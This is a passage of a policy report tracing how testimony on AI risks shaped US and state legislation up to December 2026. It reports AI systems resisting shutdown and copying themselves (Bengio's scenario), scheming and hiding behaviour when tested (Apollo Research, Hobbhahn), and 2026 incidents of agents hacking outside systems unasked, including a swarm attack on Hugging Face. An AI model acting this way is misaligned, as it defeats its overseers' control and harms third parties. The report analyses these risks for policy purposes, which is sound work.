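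Venkatasubramanian wanted Congress to require independent testing before and after release, clear lines of responsibility, and plans for reducing specific risks. He also wanted people affected by a decision to know that software was involved, to know the reasons for the decision, and to be able to appeal to a human. Companies would have to report on all of this. Givens asked for many of the same things, and also wanted federal agencies to enforce existing civil rights laws.

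Givens pointed to the Algorithmic Accountability Act and the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. Both would have made developers of high-risk systems test them and share the results with an outside regulator. The privacy bill had cleared a House committee almost unanimously in 2022, but the full House never voted on it. Members reintroduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act later in 2023, and it expired with that Congress. According to Gonzalez, Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told New York legislators in January 2026 that there had been little federal progress.

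The requests got further where the government was regulating its own use of AI. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College, testified in New York that the Biden and Trump administrations had both required impact assessments, independent review and human appeals for high-impact AI that federal agencies use or buy. The Biden administration also required agencies to look for discrimination and reduce it. But little of this can be credited to the 2023 hearing, because Congress had already ordered guidance on AI bias in 2020, through the AI in Government Act.

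### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado came closer than Congress to what the witnesses wanted. The act that Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024 covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in, decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. It required developers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also required impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The act would have put discrimination at step 4 on the scale, a binding duty with a penalty.

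Colorado's AI act was due to take effect in February 2026. The legislature moved the date to June 30, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* recounts, and in May it replaced the act. The replacement imposes no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

| Request in March 2023 | Colorado, 2024 act | Colorado, 2026 act | New York AI Act, latest version |
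|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Internal assessments | No | Outside audits, with exceptions |
| Risk-management programme | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notice that software is involved | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" | Yes |
| Status | Repealed before it took effect | Due to start January 1, 2027 | Not law |

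Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a landlord who turns down a tenant partly because of a software score must explain within 30 days what part the software played. The tenant can correct wrong data, though not the score itself, and can ask for human review. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and until 2030 must usually give a violator 60 days to fix any problem that can be fixed before taking action. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the attorney general's department, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

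The new act does strengthen the law in one respect. Using software is no defence to a claim under the state's existing discrimination laws, and a developer can share the liability if a customer used the product as intended. The act also voids contracts that shift a company's liability for its own discrimination onto the other party. These provisions help people who can already prove discrimination, but the 2024 act would have made companies look for it before anyone complained.

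### Who testified for the rewrite

The legislature replaced the act in less than two weeks. Sponsors introduced the bill on May 1, 2026, and a Senate committee heard testimony on May 5. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill 34 to 1 and the House passed it 57 to 6. Polis signed it on May 14.

The committee heard 23 witnesses in just over an hour, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). Twelve supported the bill, ten wanted to amend it and one was neutral. The supporters included the ACLU of Colorado, a disability rights group and the state's technology trade association. Those seeking amendments included Consumer Reports, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and two labour groups, though they presumably did not all want the same changes.

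The committee then adopted two amendments, but the sponsors had handed out both before the first witness spoke. The House amended the bill later that week, so some witnesses may have had more influence there. Most of the bargaining had already happened in a working group that Polis convened. Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado Legislature Kicks Off CAIA Rewrite Race* (2026) reports that supporters testified that the rewrite took six months and hundreds of hours. Those negotiations may be why the ACLU and the technology companies took the same side.

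As of December 2026, Colorado still has no law in force that specifically governs these decisions across the economy. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) wrote in *A view from DC* that the replacement law would take effect on January 1, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) had warned that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it.

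The attorney general also has to write rules for the act, and held a hearing on a draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least another 12 months on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The attorney general had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw pointed out that this promise isn't binding. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

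California regulators' own rules, under the state's privacy law, take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan explains that businesses will generally have to offer either a way to opt out of automated decisions or an appeal to a human. These rules apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement, so a company can avoid them by having a trained employee with real authority review each result.

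### What changed in New York

There is better evidence from New York that testimony changed a draft, and most of the changes favored industry. At the January 2026 hearing, Alex Peña of the Partnership for New York City, a business group, called individuals' right to sue the main problem with the New York AI Act. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 1169* lists that right in an earlier version of the bill. BillTrack50's *NY S01169* describes a later version, which only the attorney general could enforce. Several witnesses also objected to giving people five days' notice before using AI. The New York State Senate's *S. 1169-B* instead requires notice at the start of the company's dealings with the person.

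Another change matches testimony from a supporter of the bill. Danny Manimbo works for Schellman, a firm that certifies companies under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. He told the committee that a company could use this certification to show it was complying with the bill. Gonzalez noted then that the bill named no auditing standard. The new version names ISO 42001, and a satisfactory audit under that standard can replace the one the bill would otherwise require.

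This concession could weaken the bill more than it appears to. The bill's own audit must determine whether the company took reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Manimbo explained that ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI and doesn't regulate the system's outputs. A company could therefore pass without an outside auditor measuring whether its software rejects women more often than men.

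Business groups were also lobbying outside the hearing, so their testimony may not have caused the other changes. In *S.1169-A (Gonzalez) / A.8884 (Solages)*, a memo on the earlier version of the bill, the Business Council of New York State criticized the bill's definitions, its audits and the litigation it would encourage.

The concessions weren't enough to pass the bill. The earlier version had passed the Senate in June 2025 and died in the Assembly. The Senate sent the revised version to the Assembly on June 3, 2026, the last action FastDemocracy lists. That same month, both chambers passed Gonzalez's bill on chatbots and children (City & State New York, 2026). The two bills had the same Senate sponsor and went through the same session, so neither factor explains why only one passed. They had different Assembly sponsors, and the AI Act stalled in the Assembly.

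### What unions asked for and what they got

Unions at the January hearing wanted a say in how employers use AI. Odetty Tineo of DC 37 asked for a rule requiring employers to bargain with unions before bringing AI into high-risk employment settings. Tineo also wanted a ban on AI surveillance of employees and human oversight of every automated decision affecting workers. Tineo said New York City had about 1,500 vacant clerical jobs in food-aid and Medicaid services and was in no hurry to fill them because it expected AI to do the work eventually. Mia McDonald of the Communications Workers of America wanted employers to tell unions when they introduce new tools.

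The legislature responded to job loss mainly by asking for data. A bill from Senator Michelle Hinchey, S8706, would make publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees report on AI every year. Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* explains that they would have to estimate how many employees AI had displaced and how many it had led them to hire. A company that didn't report could owe $500 a day.

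Even this bill was contentious, passing 38 to 22 in the Senate and 105 to 35 in the Assembly, while the chatbot bill passed unanimously (The Post-Journal, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto the workforce report bill (National Law Review, 2026). The CHRO Association, a group for human resources executives, considers a veto plausible because Hochul has vetoed other AI bills under pressure from business (*New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report*).

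At the January hearing, Hinchey asked nearly every panel about layoffs, but the hearing probably didn't produce S8706, which appears to predate it. New York numbers Senate bills in the order members introduce them, and PolicyRisk's *New York S 8831* shows that a committee voted on S8831, a later bill, three days before the hearing.

Other measures on AI and work also rely on disclosure:

- New York's form for reporting mass layoffs asks employers whether automation played a part, according to *New York Requires Companies to Disclose AI Role in Mass Layoffs*.
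- Connecticut began requiring similar information in October 2026, as Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports.
- McDonald had supported the FAIR News Act as a protection for journalists. The bill that New York's legislature passed requires disclaimers on news content that AI wholly or substantially generates, according to TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*.
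- In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed in November 2025 that large employers report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor.

One New York law goes further by restricting the state from replacing its workers with AI, but it doesn't apply to private employers. To get Hochul's signature in December 2024, legislators agreed to end this protection in July 2028, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Worker AI Protections to Sunset in 2028 Under Hochul Changes* (2024). They also dropped a requirement that agencies test for threats to civil liberties before using AI. Tineo asked the committee to extend the law's protections to workers at private companies.

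Job loss is harder to legislate against than discrimination partly because an employer who replaces a clerk with software has usually done nothing illegal. There is also less agreement about the remedy. Alex Alonso of the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM) told the hearing that AI could eliminate about 8.8 million US jobs over five to ten years, even after allowing for obstacles such as licensing rules and customers who prefer people. Senator Andrew Gounardes then asked the industry panel whether anyone supported taxing automation to help displaced workers, and none of them committed to it.

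### The case against a new duty

The Business Council argues that state and federal discrimination laws already apply to AI systems. Colorado's legislature took the same view of its own laws, writing that using software is no defence. Givens had asked federal agencies to enforce existing laws. When Senator Gustavo Rivera asked whether companies had successfully argued in court that these laws don't cover AI, the witness from the trade group Tech:NYC couldn't point to specific cases.

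A bigger difficulty with relying on existing law is that the people it protects may never learn they have a claim. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for a job, and software passes 300 of the men but only 240 of the women. At the men's rate, 60 more women would have passed, but none of the 760 rejected women can tell whether she is one of those 60. She sees only her own rejection and may not know that software was involved. With transparency, she would know that it was, but someone would still have to compare the two groups, which is why the witnesses in 2023 wanted testing.

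This also makes discrimination harder to present at a hearing than a child's death. Witnesses do have individual stories, such as Friedler's about a woman in severe pain who lost her opioid prescription after a database confused her medical record with her dog's. But an error about one patient doesn't show that a system treats one group worse than another.

Opponents have a stronger case when they criticise vague duties. Peña argued that the New York bill would require "reasonable care" before anyone had established what that meant, and that this, combined with a right to sue and a presumption of liability, would push companies to settle even weak claims. Dropping the private right to sue answered much of this objection. Alonso said that unclear definitions in New York City's existing law on hiring software had led some employers to do more than it required and others to delay using new tools.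 Alonso also argued that rigid audit schedules could discourage companies from updating software to reduce bias.

Peña also pointed out in written testimony that people discriminate too, often without leaving a record, while a company can document and correct what its software does. A law that sends employers back to unrecorded human judgement could therefore leave some applicants worse off. That depends on how biased the software is compared with the people it replaces. Measuring that requires the kind of testing the industry witnesses didn't want outsiders to do, though the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, did support mandatory impact assessments that companies carry out themselves.

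Nobody has a good estimate of the total cost. Manimbo put an ISO 42001 audit at $20,000 to $50,000 in the first year. A bank could easily pay that, but it would be a serious expense for a small employer, so the New York bill lets a company use its own employee as auditor if an outside audit would cost more than 1 percent of its market value. If an audit cost $20,000, companies worth less than $2 million wouldn't have to hire an outside auditor. Crenshaw complained, reasonably, that Colorado's attorney general hadn't published any figures on what the draft rules would cost businesses.

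These costs would fall on many organisations. Colorado's act has no size exemption and applies to nonprofits as well as businesses. SHRM represents more than 340,000 human resources professionals, and hospitals also sent a witness to oppose parts of the New York bill. Laws on loss of control can exclude nearly all of these groups. California's SB 53 applies only to companies that train the most capable models, so most employers have no reason to lobby against it.

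## Weapons misuse and loss of control before the US Congress

Congress has not passed a law on the most advanced AI models, even though such a law would bind only a handful of companies. Bills on AI-assisted weapons and bills on loss of control have both stalled, but senators drafted a response to the weapons risk first.

The best place to compare the two risks is a Senate hearing on July 25, 2023, the second in the "Oversight of AI" series. One witness concentrated on biological weapons and two on loss of control.

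### Three witnesses and two threats

The witness on weapons was Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted AI's risks by when they would arrive. Bias and privacy problems already existed. In two to three years, people might misuse AI to cause large-scale destruction, especially with biology. Later, systems might become so autonomous that people would struggle to control them.

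In Amodei's threat model, some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that few people have and that isn't on Google or in textbooks. An AI system that supplied that knowledge would let many more people attempt an attack. Anthropic had spent six months studying this risk with biosecurity specialists and found that the models of the time could fill in some of the steps, but only "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei expected later models to fill in all of them unless developers added safeguards.

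That forecast was an extrapolation. Amodei said developers were using two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, those rates give an increase of about 6 to 20 times a year, or about 180 to 8,000 times over three years. Even the low figure is a huge increase, but it doesn't show which laboratory skills a model will have by then. Amodei described the biology study only in outline and offered senators a private briefing, so the public record contains the study's conclusion but not its data.

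In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning, described how people could lose control of AI. He compared giving an AI system a goal to writing a contract. Nobody can list every circumstance in advance, so the other party can follow the wording and still defeat the purpose. A capable system might work out that it can't achieve its goal if someone switches it off, and then resist. If it had internet access and a bank account, it might copy itself to other computers, earn money by fraud and pay people to do things for it.

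Bengio had no example of humans losing control of an AI system. He pointed to smaller failures of alignment (getting a system to do what its designers intend), such as chatbots that insult users, and argued that nobody could guarantee that a system with superhuman abilities would be unable to escape human control. He said loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years", though human-level AI might be a couple of decades away.

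In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, worried that language models absorb human goals when they learn to imitate human writing, and that nobody can inspect a model to find out which goals it has. His example was "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a journalist that it loved him and kept urging him to leave his wife. The example is memorable, but it doesn't show loss of control as defined here, because Microsoft could correct the problem by limiting conversations to five prompts.

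| | Amodei | Bengio | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of harm | A person with AI help | A system whose goal requires it to stay switched on | A system with badly specified or unknown goals |
| Evidence | Six-month study of biology, outlined only | Smaller alignment failures; theory | "Sydney"; social media algorithms; theory |
| Time frame | Two to three years | A few years to a couple of decades | Very hard to predict |
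| Main remedies | Mandatory safety tests, chip and model security, funding for measurement | Licences, registration, some bans, a treaty | A shutdown mechanism, recall of unsafe systems, a new agency |

The remedies for loss of control were much harder to draft. Bengio suggested strict rules or bans on highly advanced systems trained with methods known to produce unplanned goals, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. OpenAI had already used a form of reinforcement learning to train ChatGPT. Russell conceded that nobody knew how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit only the systems that pose an existential risk.

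Russell avoided this problem by proposing to regulate behaviour that an inspector could observe. If a system copied itself or broke into other computers, its provider would have to withdraw it from the market. The provider would also need a working way to shut down the system and all its copies. Congress could have put these rules in a bill in 2023 without any agreement about superintelligence.

Amodei preferred to address loss of control indirectly. Amodei said long-term risks were "hard to approach from a policy perspective" because they were abstract and distant, and that dealing with nearer risks would be good practice for them. The safety tests Amodei wanted could also measure whether a system could escape control, but Amodei thought biology, cyberattacks and radiological materials should come first.

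### What the senators did with the testimony

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened with loss of control. In the Tech Policy Press transcript, he says the "science fiction image" of an out-of-control device copying itself grips his constituents. He wanted a new agency that would also research countermeasures.

In the first round of questions, though, the four senators asked about elections, Google's stake in Anthropic, voice-cloning scams, privacy and musicians' incomes. None asked about biological weapons or loss of control. Senator Josh Hawley had listed his priorities as "workers, kids, consumers, and national security", and said the true nightmare was a few corporations controlling AI. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), lists one extra document, an article Hawley submitted about workers in Kenya who had screened disturbing material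 for ChatGPT.

Blumenthal combined the two threats in the second round. He described superhuman AI as a system that could develop a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply on its own. He later asked whether the law should require a way to terminate a dangerous system, and whether companies should have to report serious failures, as airlines do. Amodei endorsed both ideas. He also told the senators that truly autonomous models might not arrive much later than the weapons risk, which weakens the case for treating weapons misuse as urgent and loss of control as remote.

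### The hearings before and after

At the first hearing in the series, on May 16, 2023, Blumenthal read out a sentence in which Sam Altman of OpenAI had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman talked about jobs in his answer. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said he most feared that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reproduces the transcript.

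Altman wanted an agency to license models above a certain level of capability, and tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild". Marcus asked for a safety review before release, like the one for new drugs, but was more concerned about unreliable systems already in use. The subcommittee had therefore heard the head of the leading AI company ask for loss-of-control tests two months before Bengio and Russell appeared.

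In September 2024 the subcommittee heard from former insiders. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, said AI with broadly human abilities could arrive in as little as three years and that nobody knew how to ensure it would be safe and controlled. He also said OpenAI's newest model was the first to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan to reproduce a known threat. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told senators that the companies took the goal of building such systems entirely seriously. Both wanted protection for whistleblowers and outside checks on the companies.

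The insiders added evidence about company conduct, including weak internal security and safety work that lagged behind product launches, but they still couldn't point to a system that had escaped.

### Reasons for doubt

In September 2023, William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, gave the subcommittee the most direct case against worrying about loss of control. He called uncontrollable general AI science fiction. He argued that an AI model is a computer program limited by its training, its inputs and the kind of output it can produce, so people will always decide how much power to give it. He also argued that no country or company controls a chokepoint in AI development, and that if American firms faced strict limits, developers abroad would use other suppliers' chips.

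NVIDIA had an obvious interest in selling chips, but its argument deserves an answer. People do choose which tools to give an AI agent, but they may not be the ones who bear the risk. An agent could attack the servers of a third party who had no say in that choice.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian's earlier testimony, on algorithms that were already harming tenants and taxpayers, gave senators a different reason to focus on other harms. Even the witnesses who took loss of control seriously disagreed about how AI would advance, which could have left senators unsure how soon to act. Amodei saw steady scaling as the main driver of progress, while Russell doubted that more data and computing power alone would produce general AI and thought several conceptual breakthroughs were still missing.

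### The first proposals

Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law in September 2023. Under it, an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. To get a licence, a company would have to test models before release and report adverse incidents. Altman, Bengio and Russell had all supported licensing, and Blumenthal had raised incident reports himself.

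The framework did not name biological weapons or loss of control. Its national security section focused on keeping AI technology from China, Russia and other adversaries. It did call for "safety brakes", a term Blumenthal had quoted in July from Microsoft, which used it for a way to stop a dangerous system. But the framework's examples of safety brakes were telling people when AI makes a decision about them and letting them ask for human review, which are remedies for unfair decisions rather than loss of control.

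In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King addressed weapons misuse in a framework on what they called extreme AI risks. That December, they and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most capable models. They presented their plan as protection against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, the same four fields Amodei had named.

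The list was standard in national security policy by then, so Amodei may not have been the source. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had used a similar list but added models that evade human control. The senators could have used the order's wording on loss of control, but they left it out of their stated aims. Their bill expired about two weeks after they introduced it, when that Congress ended.

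### The 2025 bill

Loss of control got much fuller treatment in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The U.S. Senate text defines an "adverse AI incident" to include loss-of-control scenarios and "scheming behavior", meaning that a system deceives its designers or operators. The weapons language is thinner. It covers "a risk of weaponization by a foreign adversary", a foreign terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government, but doesn't mention biology or chemistry. Amodei had warned about widening the range of people who could carry out an attack, and it's unclear whether a lone American with no political cause would count as an adversary of the government.

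The bill's remedy is closest to Amodei's, although the threat it mainly addresses is closest to the one Bengio and Russell described. The Department of Energy would test advanced systems and, within 360 days, give Congress a plan for permanent oversight that could recommend licences. The department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalisation.

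The binding duty is weaker than those passages suggest. Developers would have to take part in the programme and hand over information on request, and could not release a model unless they did. But the model wouldn't have to pass the tests, so a company could take part fully, learn that its system subverts shutdown in half of them, and release it anyway without breaking this law. Amodei had asked Congress to require models to pass before release, and Russell had asked for recalls and a shutdown mechanism. The bill lists subverting shutdown as a danger but doesn't require developers to build a way to shut a system down.

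The bill's two sponsors had led the hearings, and the testimony probably kept them interested, but some of the bill's wording came from elsewhere. The bill describes scheming as a system "hiding its true capabilities and objectives". Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, had used nearly the same words in a December 2024 paper, which found that several leading models would scheme in artificial test situations. That paper gave drafters experimental evidence and a definition, neither of which Bengio or Russell could offer in 2023.

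### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI model carried out a hack without being asked to. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the hack.

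Proposals for shutting down AI models predated the incident. Russell had asked senators for a kill switch in 2023, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down. After years of argument over the remedy, the incident led two House members to take it up that week. Their version differs from Russell's in that he wanted particular behaviour to trigger the shutdown, whereas an emergency order depends on officials finding out in time.

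More incidents followed over the summer, when AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside companies and government websites. In the largest attack described to senators, about 1,000 agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Congress had previously relied on a chatbot's declarations of love as evidence, but now it had real intrusions into other people's systems. These intrusions included several steps of Bengio's worst scenario, though they weren't a takeover and don't prove that the scenario will happen. They began three years after the hearing, at the end of the period in which Amodei had expected weapons misuse to become the pressing danger.

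In mid-September Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on their 2025 bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that, according to their letter, attacks by swarms of agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had gone public with their fears the week before. The bill's definitions were already a year old, so in this case the incidents gave the sponsors a new argument for an existing text.

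The next day, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They cited the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers, and asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government, independent audits, and a federal law that would let states go further. Their first demand goes beyond the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which sets no safety standard.

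None of this led to a vote. Speaker Mike Johnson indicated that the House would not act on AI before its recess, which ran past the November election, and warned against smothering innovation. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by September 17.

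### The "rogue AI" hearing

On September 30, 2026, Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. It took place in a Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs subcommittee that also handles disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. He had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had come only the Friday before.

Five witnesses appeared, three of them from groups that study or test advanced AI. According to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, they mostly agreed that models would outgrow their developers' ability to control them. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research explained that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may hide what they would otherwise do. This is a serious problem for the 2025 bill, because a government test is informative only if the model behaves the same way afterwards. Hobbhahn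 wanted independent researchers to have employee-level access throughout development, and he wanted developers to keep models' written reasoning readable so that people can check it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, was more concerned about speed. He said that AI now writes nearly all the code at the leading companies and that future swarms could be hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He asked Congress to make companies disclose incident logs and how much computing power they use for safety research. He also suggested requiring them to put fewer resources into making their models more capable.

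Hawley focused mainly on liability. The day before the hearing, he had announced a bill to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He and Senator Chris Murphy planned to call it the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, explained that existing criminal law may not be enough because hacking offences often require intent. If a company tells an AI agent to finish a large calculation, and the agent breaks into a hospital's servers for more computing power, no person intended the hack. A recklessness standard would let a court ask instead whether the company had ignored an obvious danger. Ohm went further and recommended strict liability for serious injuries and deaths, which would make the company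 pay even if it had been careful. He also wanted victims to be able to sue under the federal hacking statute.

Ohm doubted that everything required a new statute. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes him praising the common law as flexible enough to handle new situations, and he thought state tort law and the FTC's powers over unfair practices could already hold companies to account. That makes sense for a hacked business that knows who attacked it, but existing law helps less when an escaped system causes more damage than its developer could pay for.

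Even after the incidents, most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee stressed competition with China. Senator Rick Scott said the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life, and Senator Joni Ernst said the country must not fall behind. Senator Ashley Moody did ask about incident reporting, and the Democrats pressed for mandatory standards. The day before, the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments by AI companies, which Trump called "morally binding".

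### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the kill-switch bill. Its cosponsors include the Democrat Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives the FRONTIER Act's number as H.R. 9925.

The July 22 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers both weapons misuse and loss of control in its definition of catastrophic risk. Its thresholds of death, injury and damage are the same as in California's SB 53. The ways a model can cause such a catastrophe include giving "assistance that is not publicly available" with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, "evading control of such developer or a user", and committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

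The rest of the definition also follows SB 53 closely. So the bill's language on loss of control came mainly from a state law that predates the OpenAI hack, even though the House members introduced the bill soon after the hack.

The FRONTIER Act covers loss of control more broadly than California's SB 53, which treats it as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The federal bill lists "Loss of control of such model" with no injury requirement, so an agent that escaped and hacked a website without hurting anyone would count, though the definitions section doesn't say what losing control means. The bill has no equivalent entry for weapons misuse. If a model gave a terrorist the missing steps for a pathogen but police stopped the attack, the incident wouldn't meet the definition of a critical safety incident because no harm had resulted.

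The July text sets two tiers of duties for developers. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit. For those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed outside organisation would also judge whether the company's precautions were good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test could permit a very dangerous model if its developer expected enormous benefits, and Amodei and Russell had both told senators that the benefits could be enormous.

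Trahan has since put forward a revised version. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the bill still sets no binding federal safety standards, but would let the government block dangerous models and would not override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which is close to the licensing Altman proposed in 2023.

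The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to what the September witnesses requested. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hobbhahn, Ohm and Kokotajlo had asked for something similar on each point two months earlier. This doesn't show that the hearing produced the draft, because Hawley had announced his liability plan before they spoke, and AI companies were discussing a slower pace and placing evaluators inside their companies that autumn. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

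None of these proposals is law. The table places the ones with known aims or definitions on the five-step scale, as their sponsors wrote them.

| Proposal | Weapons misuse | Loss of control | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework, 2023 | Not named | Not named | Outline only |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | Step 3 or higher | Not a stated aim | Expired January 2025 |
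| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Step 4, as "weaponization" | Step 4 | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Step 4 | Step 4 | Not law; since revised |

### Why weapons came first

Through 2024, senators had heard about both risks, but only weapons misuse had become the stated aim of a bill. That record alone would support the idea that testimony about loss of control is less likely to make it into legislation. Of the two later bills in the table, however, one puts loss of control ahead of weapons misuse and the other gives them equal weight.

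The lack of a past case is the most obvious explanation for the delay, and the rush of activity after July 2026 supports it, but it can't be the whole explanation because Amodei had no past case either. The Anthropic study had found only early signs of danger, and the Romney group acted anyway. Senators did, however, already know what a biological attack looks like, for example from the anthrax letters of 2001, so they only had to imagine more people being able to carry one out, whereas with loss of control they had to imagine the whole event.

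Weapons also fell within the remit of existing committees. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, had raised similar concerns before the Senate Homeland Security Committee in March 2023, at the hearing where Venkatasubramanian spoke about discrimination. Reed chaired the Armed Services Committee when the Romney group published its plan. Loss of control came before a Homeland Security subcommittee three and a half years after weapons came before the full committee, and it was presented as a series of cyberattacks, a kind of threat the committee already dealt with. The 2025 bill had gone to the Commerce Committee. This fits the suggestion by Hung and colleagues that risks do better when they match an established category, though a few bills are weak evidence.

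Disagreement among witnesses probably made it easier for Congress to postpone action on loss of control. Dally dismissed the risk and Amodei recommended approaching it indirectly, while nobody on the July 2023 panel disputed the weapons risk. Yet Hawley and Blumenthal wrote their bill without waiting for a consensus, and broad agreement among the witnesses in September 2026 didn't get the bill a vote.

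Industry opposition better explains why neither risk has reached federal law. Testing, licensing and audits cost a company the same whether the government is looking for weapons knowledge or signs of escape, so opponents have little reason to single out loss of control. The industry hasn't been united, either. Altman and Amodei both asked for mandatory rules in 2023, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had held dozens of recent meetings with members of Congress about safety legislation. Hawley complained that the companies wanted to write the rules themselves and be exempt from antitrust law. The clearest resistance that autumn came from the president and the Speaker, who both objected to burdensome AI regulation in general.

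## How California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced AI models, but Congress has not. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three laws count a model that escapes its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophe, along with a model that helps someone build a weapon. But they impose few duties that specifically address escape, and California's legislature removed some such duties from SB 53 shortly before passing it.

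### What a drafter needs

To turn a witness's warning that AI might escape human control into a legal duty, a drafter has to decide details the witness can leave out: who is responsible, what conduct counts, how that conduct must be connected to the harm, how much harm is enough, and who enforces the rule.

Harm from weapons is fairly easy to write into law. Suppose someone uses a chatbot to make a nerve agent and releases it in a railway station. That person has committed a crime under existing law, and the legislature can give the chatbot's developer a separate duty to guard against such use. The developer can test whether the chatbot provides what SB 53 describes as "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. After an attack, investigators know how to trace the materials and instructions, hospitals can count the victims, and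 prosecutors can open a case.

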